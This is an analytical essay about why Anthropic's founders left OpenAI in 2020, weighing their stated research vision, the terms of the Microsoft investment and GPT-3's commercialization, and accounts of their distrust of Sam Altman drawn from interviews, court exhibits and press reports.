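Michael Froman, who chaired the event at the Council, raised the cynical view that Anthropic's talk of its mission was all marketing. Amodei pointed to Anthropic's actions, including its interpretability research and its responsible scaling policy, a commitment to tighten safeguards as its models become more dangerous. The LessWrong post *Anthropic leadership conversation* is less favorable about that policy, describing a later version as mostly just "more flexible and nuanced". But even a perfect record since 2021 would be evidence about Anthropic's founders, and little evidence of how seriously OpenAI's leaders took safety in 2020.

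Daniela Amodei has continued to describe the departure more gently than her brother. In an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June 2026, she said that the founders were "running towards something, versus running away from something". She said OpenAI was "in the same zone" as the organization they imagined, but not quite the same, and it had seemed easier to create what they wanted in a new company. In 2022 she had talked mainly about a research bet, but now she talked about values, responsibility and the founders' integrity. Talk of values had appeared by February 2024, when Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024) introduced her as speaking about how the co-founders had built values into their tools "from day one".

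The founders have consistently said that they shared a commitment to scaling and safety, trusted each other closely, and wanted an organization of their own. The public record from 2021 supports much of this, since Olah described nearly the same research plan within months of leaving. The criticism of OpenAI's leaders came later. Dario Amodei may have felt freer to say what he had thought all along as the hope of working together faded. He may also have come to think worse of OpenAI because of what it did after he left, or because it was now his main competitor. His interviews alone aren't enough to tell which.

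### Seven friends, two of them managers

The claim that the founders trusted one another is the easiest part of the story to believe. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic released in December 2024, Jared Kaplan says he went into AI because he was bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Dario Amodei had persuaded him by showing him results from AI models until he agreed that they were very general. In Coconote's transcript of the same conversation, Olah recalls meeting several of the others when he was 19 and visiting the Bay Area. Daniela Amodei says in McDowell that Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish had been roommates, and that McCandlish and Kaplan had worked together at Stanford.

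These friendships began years before anyone had a reason to leave OpenAI, and they help explain why so many people left at once. If a few close friends decide to start a company, the others may join because they prefer working with their friends, even if they have no grievance of their own.

But Daniela Amodei also said that she and her brother had managed all the other co-founders at OpenAI, and that most of them had reported to both siblings. The founders' agreement is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI had the wrong approach than if seven senior people had concluded this independently. Two managers and five people who had worked for them, most of them old friends, could easily have reached the same view by talking to each other. They could still have been right, and the five were senior people who wouldn't simply have followed a boss.

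### What was left to disagree about

If OpenAI accepted scaling, it is hard to see what the dispute over research direction was. In its own notice, OpenAI credited Dario Amodei with setting that direction together with Ilya Sutskever. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Sutskever might have been the first person to hold views like his own about scaling. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI, which had just put a great deal of money and computing power into GPT-3, so the founders had mostly gotten their way on the biggest research question of the time.

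They may have disagreed about everything else OpenAI was working on. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin described an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in November 2019, when Amodei became vice president of research. Altman told the board that Amodei had agreed not to "denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when other people wanted to bet on them. The email was private and written a year before the departures, and it fits the founders' story well. Someone who wants a whole organization to make one bet will be visibly unhappy in a laboratory that makes several. But the email gives only Altman's side, and the quoted part doesn't identify the projects. The promise could also be about Amodei's manners as much as his research views.

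Another possibility is that they disagreed about the place of safety, as Amodei's interviews from 2024 and 2025 suggest. But the two sides described similar plans, apart from OpenAI's mention of product. OpenAI announced in December 2020 that it would integrate research, product and safety more closely, and the founders wanted to wrap safety research around every project. The complaint must therefore be that OpenAI's leaders didn't mean what they said or wouldn't act on it. That may be true, but when Fridman and Froman asked Amodei about leaving, he didn't describe any particular decision in which OpenAI's leaders had neglected safety. Without such an example, an outsider can't judge the complaint.

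The remaining disagreement was most likely about who made the decisions. In 2022 Amodei said he had wanted an organization that could make "all its strategic decisions" with the bet in mind. Those would include when to release a model, which partners to work with and on what terms, whom to hire, and how to divide the computing power. A vice president of research doesn't control all of that. Hagey and Jin report that when Altman came to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Greg Brockman, another co-founder. Under the 2019 arrangement, he reported to Altman. A researcher might need to go around the chief executive to get a say in how the company used the results, but not just to run different experiments.

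This account comes from interviews Hagey and Jin did years later with employees and people close to the leaders, so the exact terms may be wrong. Even if they are roughly right, they don't mean the vision was a pretext. People usually care who makes a decision because they expect different people to decide differently. But the founders' phrase "focused research bet" makes the dispute sound more like a difference between research programmes than it probably was.

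The way Anthropic is set up fits this reading. According to its October 2026 filing, the seven founders will hold a narrow majority of shareholders' votes on general matters after the company's stock-market listing, so nobody can easily overrule them there. But they gave up some of the most important control, because a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of its board. The filing also commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity", a purpose it must balance against its shareholders' financial interests. The web page for the listing introduces the founders' letter with their belief that AI is among "the most consequential technologies in human history". This official version of the vision is close to what Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations. All this is weaker evidence about the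 founders' thinking in 2020, because Daniela Amodei said they took a while to work out the right legal form.

### The memo on market and public-good companies

The best evidence that the vision predates Anthropic is a long memo, described by Hagey and Jin, that Dario Amodei wrote during his final weeks at OpenAI. He divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling products that benefit people, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

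If the description is accurate, Amodei wrote down his different idea of an AI company before he left OpenAI, rather than making it up later to suit Anthropic's image. It also agrees with two public statements from the time. OpenAI wrote in December 2020 that the new project would probably do less product development and more research, and Anthropic said in May 2021 that it would concentrate on research for the time being and deploy its systems later. The 25 percent means that he expected to sell things from the beginning, so Amodei, at least, doesn't seem to have planned the pure research laboratory that some people accuse Anthropic of abandoning.

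Hagey and Jin summarize the memo without quoting it, however, so its tone, qualifications and intended readers are unknown. It isn't clear whether the percentages measure money, staff, effort or something looser. Olah's made-up figures from 2021, in which Anthropic spent 50 or 70 percent of its effort on safety, are in the same range, but that could be a coincidence. One founder wrote the memo, so it isn't evidence of what the other six thought.

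The memo's timing is a bigger problem, because Amodei wrote it when a group had already formed around him to start a company, and people who have decided to leave often work out their best reasons afterwards. A memo written in early 2019, before the Microsoft deal and the worst of the quarrels among OpenAI's executives, would be much stronger evidence that the vision caused the departure.

The memo also doesn't quite match the explanation the founders gave later. In the interviews, they said they differed from others in their commitment to scaling together with safety. The memo, as Hagey and Jin describe it, distinguishes companies by how far they exist to sell products, and criticizes OpenAI on that basis. Amodei can consistently believe that a company should sell some things and that OpenAI was too devoted to selling them. But anyone who uses the memo to support the founders' account has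 to accept that commerce was a larger part of the disagreement than his flat denial to Fridman suggests.

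## The explanation from the Microsoft deal and the commercial turn

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the obvious place to look for evidence that commerce played a larger part in the split than Dario Amodei told Fridman. It was also the first specific explanation to appear in print, in the Financial Times in May 2021. The case for this explanation begins with two promises OpenAI had made, to put humanity ahead of its investors and to stand aside for a safety-minded rival if one got close to AGI first. In 2019 OpenAI needed a great deal of money, and it gave Microsoft, which supplied most of it, rights that could interfere with both promises. In 2020 it started selling access to its most powerful model and licensed the model itself to Microsoft. Before the end of that year, some of the people who had cared most about the promises were leaving.

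This explanation usually combines two complaints, one about a contract OpenAI signed in 2019 and another about what it sold in 2020. Someone could make either complaint without the other.

### What Microsoft got for its billion

OpenAI and Microsoft didn't disclose the exact terms when they announced the deal, as Kahn (2019) noted that week in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. Most of the details came out years later, through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The 36-page contract became public as a trial exhibit, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Before the trial, the technology news site GeekWire had reviewed more than 200 court documents, many of them exhibits that Musk's side had picked to support its claims. That selection is a reason to be careful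 with the emails among them, but it matters less for the terms of the deal.

According to GeekWire, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing.

Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI ever achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement, which referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies". The contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the Charter, and under the terms that applied until 2025, OpenAI's own board could declare that OpenAI had achieved it.

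Microsoft also gained an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to the partners, and any merger or dissolution. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, listed these among the "Major Decisions" that needed approval from a majority of the limited partners (roughly, the outside investors), counted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the total, so the other investors could not approve a decision it opposed.

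### Why the deal might make a dangerous model hard to withhold

The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that the safety staff objected because they feared the commitments to Microsoft could stop them from withholding a model that turned out to be dangerous. In the chapter "Gods and Demons", she adds that Amodei thought Altman hadn't been open about the deal.

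OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2, five months before the Microsoft deal, helps explain why anyone would worry about this. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI had a right to the model, and OpenAI could withhold it without anyone's permission.

Suppose OpenAI trained a new model after July 2019 and its safety researchers found something alarming. Microsoft had a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, so it might have a claim on the model even if OpenAI decided not to release it publicly.

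The exception for AGI probably wouldn't help, because the contract defined AGI by economic usefulness, and a model can be dangerous long before it can do most people's jobs. A model that was excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else would count as pre-AGI technology, so the deal with Microsoft could easily cover the cases that most worried the researchers.

Even if the contract let OpenAI refuse, refusing would have been expensive, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers and would soon want more of Microsoft's money. GeekWire quotes an email that Altman sent to Microsoft's team in February 2021, during negotiations over the next investment, saying his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The email came too late to have influenced the departures, and people do write such things to investors. But it shows the sort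 of pressure that a safety researcher with an inconvenient test result would have faced.

OpenAI described the deal differently at the time. Greg Brockman, then its chairman, told Fortune in July 2019 that OpenAI could license any given technology to Microsoft but had no obligation to do so. If that was accurate, the first step of the argument fails, because OpenAI could have refused. Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3, agreed in September 2020, gives Brockman's account some support, since there would have been less need for a new agreement if the 2019 contract had already handed over everything automatically. But the new agreement may only have added the exclusivity.

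Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told jurors in May 2026 that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Another Microsoft executive, Michael Wetter, said in a deposition that the company had no seat on OpenAI's board and "zero voting rights".

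This is a decent answer to Musk, who has accused Microsoft of capturing OpenAI. It's a much weaker answer to the safety staff, because they were worried about access. A company with a copy of a dangerous model and the right to sell it can do so without controlling the lab that made it.

The veto only let Microsoft refuse approval. Some critics of the deal err in the other direction and treat it as a power to force a release. The worry about withholding models therefore depends on the licence and on OpenAI's need for money, while the veto mattered for a different promise.

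The fear was reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't show that the contract would have forced OpenAI to hand over a model it considered dangerous. The weaker claim, that the deal gave OpenAI more to lose by being cautious, is very hard to deny.

### The promise to help a rival

The veto affected the Charter's merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI wrote the clause because it was worried about a race in the last stages of building AGI, "without time for adequate safety precautions". For example, two laboratories that are each about a year from AGI might both want to spend six months testing, but skip it because each expects the other to use that time to win. If the one slightly behind has promised in advance to stop competing and help, the leader can do the testing without being overtaken by it.

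The clause applied only to a safety-minded rival, typically one with a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, but it was still one of the few parts of the Charter that would require OpenAI to stop competing. This made it valuable to people who worried about a race, but awkward for Microsoft, which had just invested $1 billion.

The clause was especially awkward for Microsoft. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google at training models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. So Microsoft was investing partly to catch up with Google, which owned DeepMind, probably the laboratory most likely to reach AGI before OpenAI. Anyone at OpenAI who took the clause literally had to consider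 that OpenAI might one day stop its own work to help Microsoft's competitor. Microsoft is unlikely to have agreed to that.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz give the fullest account of what happened next in an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, says they drew on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. The blogger known as thezvi quotes the central passage in *OpenAI #16*.

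During the negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that someone had added a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud, pointing at the text, and eventually got another colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the magazine that he doesn't remember this.

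Court records support part of the story. Amodei says that in June 2019 he found a provision granting a power to block mergers, and GeekWire describes an OpenAI memo from the same month that gave Microsoft a say over any merger. Musk's lawyers filed that memo in a case to which Amodei isn't a party, so we can be fairly confident that the provision existed and that Amodei read it correctly. The rights also had practical effect, since OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval under the same set of rights in 2025 before it could restructure its for-profit arm.

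Amodei's side claims that Altman had agreed to protect the clause, that someone added the provision late, and that Altman denied it to Amodei in person. The memo doesn't show any of this. The unnamed colleague could confirm or contradict the last claim, but the coverage doesn't say whether he or she has. Altman's reply is weaker than a denial. He may really have forgotten a single argument from seven years earlier, though most people would remember being made to listen to a contract read aloud.

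The confrontation could have a fairly innocent explanation. On paper, the approval right belonged to a majority of the investors, and investors often ask for a vote on mergers. If Amodei said that Microsoft could block a merger, Altman might have thought of this as a routine right of the investors in general and answered that there was no such provision. He would still have been wrong, because Microsoft's 85 percent gave it a majority on its own, and a chief executive closing a billion-dollar deal ought to know that. But he would have been careless rather than dishonest. The coverage neither favours this version nor rules it out.

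The "eighty per cent" is not a measurement. The Charter also promises broadly shared benefits, safety research and cooperation with other institutions, and a merger veto would affect none of these. Even the clause in which OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" the other project doesn't mention a merger. OpenAI could have kept that promise without merging, by stopping the training of new models and lending out its researchers.

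Amodei's anger still makes sense. The most useful help OpenAI could give a rival would be its models, people and computing power together, which is hard to arrange without a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. Microsoft had to approve any of these. The clause also left the details to be worked out later, so it was partly a promise to negotiate in good faith, and OpenAI had now given a say in that negotiation to a company with strong reasons to refuse.

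Amodei stayed another year and a half after reading the provision aloud. If it was the reason he left, something must have happened in between to make it matter more.

### Selling GPT-3

The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI began to sell products. In a July 2019 announcement quoted by Willison, OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Licensing technology to Microsoft was supposed to make this unnecessary. Less than a year later, OpenAI released the GPT-3 interface and called it a commercial product. By its own standard, it had changed its focus. The announcement is better evidence for a commercial turn than anything those who left have said since, because OpenAI wrote it before there was any dispute.

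Some people had doubts about the commercial structure before there was a product. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz report that Holden Karnofsky, a board member, objected to the creation of the for-profit arm because he thought it severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said. Notes from the time show that he voted against it, but the official minutes record an abstention. OpenAI stands by the minutes and says several employees recall him abstaining. Karnofsky is Daniela Amodei's husband, so the Amodeis probably heard his criticism directly. His objection was about money and fairness to the nonprofit, though, and had little to do with dangerous models.

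Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was also unimpressed by the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI presented as protection against its own greed. She wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". OpenAI's safety staff couldn't have read her email, but anyone inside OpenAI could have made the same comparison.

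Hao describes a disagreement inside OpenAI over the release of GPT-3. Her summary of Amodei's general position in *Gods and Demons* helps explain how someone could lead the work of building the model and still object to how it was released. He wanted to accelerate AI development "while throttling AI adoption". On this view, researchers should build powerful models quickly so that they can study them, but the rest of the world should get access slowly. This fits well with the founders' argument that safety research needs the largest models. It also means the dispute would have been about the pace and terms of release, and both sides could have been proud of GPT-3 itself.

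OpenAI's two ways of selling GPT-3 look quite different from this position. With the interface, OpenAI kept the model on its own side and could refuse a customer or cut one off. Someone with Amodei's views could have helped to build that kind of control with a clear conscience. The exclusive licence gave Microsoft access to the model itself, and with it some of that control. If one of the two bothered the safety staff more, it was probably the licence, which came three months before the departures.

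Musk tweeted that the licence seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. In October 2020, according to notes that GeekWire found cited in a court order, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that their company was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they should give Musk's view some thought. If Microsoft's leaders were discussing this, people at OpenAI had probably thought of it too. But nobody has published a note or email from that autumn in which any of those who left complained about the licence.

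Hao adds a more personal grievance. Much of what made OpenAI commercially successful began as safety work, including the scaling laws and the method of training models on people's preferences. She writes that many people who worried about catastrophic AI came to feel the company had co-opted their work and twisted it into something opposed to their values, and they blamed Altman. It would be understandable if the people who left felt this way, since they had done a lot of that work.

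But Hao describes this as a feeling that spread from the split onwards, which makes it poor evidence of why anyone left, and she doesn't attribute it to Amodei in particular. The story also fits her book's thesis. Pedro Doria's wiki summarizes *Empire of AI* as arguing that the material demands of building the largest models gradually eroded OpenAI's founding idealism. Hao would naturally notice occasions when commerce came between colleagues. She may well be right about them, but we would need evidence from 2020 to conclude that resentment over co-opted research drove anyone out.

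OpenAI's later actions make the commercial explanation look stronger than it should. In March 2021 it closed a second deal with Microsoft, for up to $2 billion, which neither company disclosed until 2023. By 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati discussed in her deposition, the goal that people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, and Altman had told staff that Microsoft wanted to see it before investing again. If those who left had predicted in 2020 that sales would come to dominate OpenAI, they could now point to a lot of evidence. But that evidence would not show that they left for this reason, and Amodei's memo about market companies is the only known document from the time in which a founder made anything like this criticism.

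### Amodei's denial

In November 2024, Lex Fridman asked Amodei on his podcast why he had left OpenAI. Amodei brought up the Microsoft explanation himself, as an example of misinformation. He called the claim that the founders had left because they didn't like the deal with Microsoft "false", but added that there had been much discussion and "a lot of questions about exactly how we do the deal with Microsoft".

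He rejected the commercial explanation in the same way. His team had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI commercialized, and he had been involved in commercializing it. He said the real issue was "how do you do it", meaning how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly.

Amodei's account to Fridman seems to conflict with the New Yorker's, in which he thought the deal had betrayed most of the Charter. He may have told Fridman the truth, or only the part of it that was convenient.

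The easiest way to reconcile the two is that Amodei accepted the deal and objected to some of its terms. His ranked list of safety demands suggests that he expected the deal to go ahead and wanted conditions attached, rather than that he opposed taking Microsoft's money at all. The Charter he helped to draft said that OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", and he wanted to train very large models, which required funding. In his qualification to Fridman, about exactly how to do the deal, he was describing the same dispute in mild terms.

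One weakness of this reading is that the term he objected to concerned the demand he had ranked first, and he lost, so it would be strange to say he was otherwise happy with the deal. But he didn't tell Fridman that he had liked it. He denied that the founders left because they disliked it, and he could have disliked it for a year and a half and then left over something else.

The deal may also have mattered mainly because of what Amodei learned from it about Altman. If the New Yorker's account is right, Altman gave him a promise on the point he cared about most, Amodei found that the contract contradicted it, and Altman then denied what was written there. Working for someone whose assurances are worthless is much harder than losing an argument about merger rights, because every later safety commitment depends on those assurances. Hao presents the deal this way in *Gods and Demons*, where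 she lists Altman's lack of transparency about it alongside his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. She says Amodei found both alarming in someone who might control AGI.

To test this reading, suppose Altman had told Amodei openly in June 2019 that Microsoft insisted on the veto, that OpenAI would run out of money without the deal, and that he was sorry. The clause would have been just as damaged. If Amodei would have complained but stayed, then the contract itself didn't drive him out, and "False" is an accurate answer to the claim he was rejecting. It would also be rather misleading, because most listeners would conclude that the Microsoft deal had little to do with his leaving. Marantz's comments in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* also fit this reading. He says that he and Farrow found no single smoking gun about Altman, only many small incidents that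 added up. He was talking about why the board fired Altman in 2023, but if Amodei's distrust built up in a similar way, the veto would have been one incident among several, and perhaps the first big one.

A more cynical reader will point out that by November 2024 Amazon and Google had each put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and both sold its models to their cloud customers. Amodei could hardly tell a large audience that he had left OpenAI because it took money from a technology giant in exchange for commercial rights. He could hardly cite commercialization either, since Anthropic was by then selling AI aggressively itself.

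This gave him a strong motive to deny the Microsoft explanation, so his word alone isn't enough, but there is other evidence for the denial. In May 2021, before Anthropic had either partner, he was already talking about deploying its systems. He set aside a quarter of his ideal company for the market in the memo he wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. He also clearly helped build GPT-3. This evidence suggests that he didn't object to selling AI or to taking investors' money as such. His partners may explain why he answered with a flat "False" when something like "partly" would have been closer to the truth.

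Finally, the two accounts may contradict each other. In 2021, two Financial Times sources linked the split to differences that followed Microsoft's investment, and the notes show that Amodei was furious about the deal. When he told Fridman why "we" left, he was speaking for a group whose members could have had different reasons. Another founder might have left mostly because of Microsoft, in which case the denial would be true of Amodei but not of the whole group.

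This can't be ruled out, but it isn't the most likely reading. Someone furious about one clause, and about how he found out about it, could have given Fridman's audience Amodei's answer without lying, if he was happy for them to miss the interesting part. A note from late 2020 in which Amodei gave the veto or the licence as his reason for leaving would show that the denial was false. The later quarrels that thezvi quotes from the New Yorker's account of the notes are about what Altman had said and whether he would admit it, and Microsoft doesn't come up in them.

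## The explanation from distrust of Sam Altman

Those later disputes over Altman's honesty suggest a third explanation, that Amodei and the people closest to him left because they no longer trusted Altman. Anthropic's founders mostly agreed with OpenAI about scaling and didn't object to selling AI as such, which is a problem for the first two explanations but not for this one.

### Two promises in 2018

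The trouble started more than a year before the Microsoft deal. In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing what each employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Amodei considered the layoffs needlessly cruel, according to Hagey and Jin's Journal report in To Vima. After Musk left in early 2018, Altman met Amodei, and they agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that the two wouldn't be in charge, and Altman promised.

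Amodei soon heard about another promise when Brockman mentioned, in a meeting about who would report to whom, that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt this conflicted with what Altman had told him. His reaction is understandable, since a chief executive has to keep two colleagues happy if they can fire him.

There is good evidence for the promise to Brockman and Sutskever. In a passage from The New Yorker that thezvi quotes, all three men confirm a pact under which Altman would resign if the other two thought it necessary. Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic", and said Altman had offered it "unilaterally", over their objections. Altman disputed that he had traded it for the top job, which he said he took only because people asked him to. When the board later learned of the pact, it was alarmed that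 its chief executive had, in effect, appointed a shadow board.

The promise to Amodei is less certain. The report of it comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, and only Altman and Amodei appear to have been at the meeting, so the story probably started with Amodei.

Even if Altman made both promises, they don't strictly contradict each other. Brockman and Sutskever could have had no say in running OpenAI day to day and still have been able to ask Altman to leave as a last resort, which by Brockman's account they could do only together. But Altman would have known that Amodei cared a great deal about how much power those two had, and he didn't tell Amodei about the pact. It's fairer to accuse Altman of concealing the pact than of lying, though concealment can damage trust just as much.

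Amodei nevertheless stayed for almost three more years, and in November 2019 he accepted a promotion that had him reporting directly to Altman. By then he knew about the pact, and five months earlier he had argued with Altman over whether the Microsoft contract contained a merger veto. Someone who had completely given up on Altman's honesty is unlikely to have agreed to work more closely with him. If distrust drove Amodei out, it must have become much worse in his last year.

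### The confrontation in early 2020

A few months after the promotion, Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and accused them of working against him. The Journal's order of events suggests this was in early 2020. Two detailed accounts of the meeting appeared within weeks of each other in spring 2026, and Altman gave The New Yorker a much shorter one.

| Version | What Altman accused them of | What the executive did | What Altman did next | Where it comes from |
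|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Journal, in To Vima | Plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback | Said she had no idea what he was talking about | Denied having said it | Unnamed employees, former employees and people close to the leaders |
| The New Yorker, quoted by thezvi | Plotting a coup, which he had on "good authority" | Denied having said anything | Denied having made the claim | Amodei's notes, except for Altman's denial |
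| Altman | Only "political behavior" | — | — | His memory, about six years later |

In all three versions, Altman accused the siblings of some kind of disloyalty at a meeting. In the two longer versions, he said he had heard it from a senior executive, and Daniela brought her in to ask her about it. By the end, four people were in the room: Altman, the two Amodeis and the executive, whom neither report names.

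The three descriptions of the charge may be more alike than they sound. A chief executive whose board can fire him might well see a campaign of complaints to that board as a coup, and six years later might prefer to call it political behaviour. Daniela's husband was on the board, which gave Altman another reason to worry about what its members were hearing.

Altman's denial matters most for the question of trust. A boss can make a false accusation in good faith, but it's hard to excuse denying something he said a few minutes earlier to the same people. The denial is also the part with the weakest evidence. The New Yorker took the accusation and the executive's answer from Amodei's notes, but it took Altman's "I didn't even say that", and Daniela's reply, "You just said that", from one person who had been briefed on the exchange. The Journal also reports the denial, but its source may be the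 same person or someone who heard the story from the Amodeis, so its report may not be independent confirmation.

The denial probably happened in some form. Altman told The New Yorker that its account was "not quite his recollection", a mild response to a story in which he lies to two colleagues' faces. His correction was about the charge rather than the denial.

That correction suggests a more innocent reading. If Altman had complained about politics and Daniela then asked the executive about a coup, he may have been denying only that he had used the word "coup". Or the executive may have complained to him privately and not wanted to repeat the complaint in front of two angry colleagues. Altman would then have had to choose between exposing her and looking dishonest. The executive could probably settle the matter by speaking publicly.

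Altman's suspicion wasn't absurd either. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for his book *The AGI Chronicles* and published an article on the split in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to 龙's Chinese summary of the article, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei considered moving to DeepMind in 2019, and Jared Kaplan suggested that he instead take everyone who cared about safety and start a company. Altman could have heard rumours of plans to leave and mistaken them for a plot to remove him.

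### A longer customer list

Roose reports that Amodei began to record times when he thought Altman had misled him. In one case, during the private testing of GPT-3, Amodei asked Altman which customers OpenAI had approved, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a second, longer list of approved customers that Altman hadn't mentioned.

This mattered because Amodei couldn't judge whether OpenAI's control over access to GPT-3 was working unless he knew who the customers were. Another Chinese summary of Roose's article, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), adds that he suspected managers of bypassing the approval process to sell faster. He may have been right, but customer lists also change quickly during a product launch, and a list that was merely out of date would have looked much the same to him.

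In another disagreement from 2020, nobody felt deceived. Altman met the rapper Kanye West and suggested letting him test GPT-3. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award, and his mental state seemed very unstable. Altman's colleague Jack Clark thought giving him access was a bad idea and stopped it. The episode might have made people doubt Altman's judgment, but it gave them no reason to doubt his honesty, because he had been open about what he wanted.

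Most of the evidence against Altman comes from incidents about as small as the customer list. Ronan Farrow told WNYC Studios that colleagues had once heard Altman claim to be a champion table tennis player, then found he was one of the worst in the office. Altman says this was probably a joke. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and by Farrow's account most of them felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. If they are right, no single incident would have looked like a good reason to resign, and the people who did resign would have struggled to explain their reasons to outsiders.

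### How the explanation became public

None of the people who left publicly accused Altman of dishonesty in 2021. Roose's reporting largely explains why. According to 龙's summary of it, both sides signed a mutual non-disparagement agreement when the founders negotiated their exit, as Piper had guessed.

Doubts about Altman's honesty became front-page news in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him for not being "consistently candid" and reinstated him within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later testified that there had been "no one single cause" for the firing. According to Fortune (2026), she described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed in testimony that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another.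 He later regretted his part in the firing, and said he had signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

Toner and Sutskever weren't talking about why anyone had left in 2020. But Sutskever's view is useful corroboration, because he had no obvious reason to take Amodei's side. Amodei had wanted him and one other person kept out of charge in 2018, and Farrow and Marantz write, in a passage thezvi quotes, that Amodei and Sutskever were never close friends. They still reached similar conclusions. Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour made it harder to create a safe AGI, and Amodei wrote, apparently in the notes he kept at OpenAI, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

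Altman's firing in November 2023 also makes later testimony less reliable. After it, anyone asked why the Anthropic founders had left could draw on a well-known story in which the problem at OpenAI was Altman's lack of candour. Someone who had left mostly over research or products might sincerely remember having foreseen the trouble. Amodei's sentence about Altman is stronger evidence than interviews from 2024 or later, provided he wrote it before he left.

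By 2023, Amodei had a very low opinion of Altman, at least in private. Roose reports that he called Altman and OpenAI "evil" in Anthropic's internal messages, and that a communications executive asked him to delete this during the crisis over Altman's firing, in case it leaked. In July 2023, he had told Fortune only that Anthropic's founders trusted one another.

In 2025, Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's biography of Altman brought the earlier distrust to a wider audience. Hagey later co-wrote the Journal report. That June, Fortune (2025) cited Hao's book for the Amodeis' criticisms of Altman and reported them alongside similar doubts from people who had stayed. Mira Murati, for example, had told staff in 2023 that she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

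In March 2026, a message from Amodei to his staff leaked. OpenAI had just agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, while the government was punishing Anthropic for failing to reach a similar agreement. Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Amodei called many of Altman's comments "straight up lies" and "gaslighting". Amodei also wrote that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". The message is weak evidence of what he thought in 2020, because he was furious about something that had happened that week, although "often" suggests he was also thinking of earlier events.

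Three months later he said something similar on camera, when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him what had really happened at OpenAI in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said that people can have many valid disagreements about safety, and that he had had some with OpenAI's leaders, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". People at Anthropic disagreed with him too, he said. He said it was very hard to stay because he felt that the others weren't honest, that their values weren't what they claimed, and that they weren't "in it for the reasons that they say". He then asked why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

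This is the clearest statement of the distrust explanation by any of the founders, and it goes well beyond his hint to Fridman in 2024. But in his answer to Chang he said "someone" and "they" rather than naming Altman. He may have been avoiding a breach of the non-disparagement agreement, or may also have meant Brockman, whom he had refused to keep working with.

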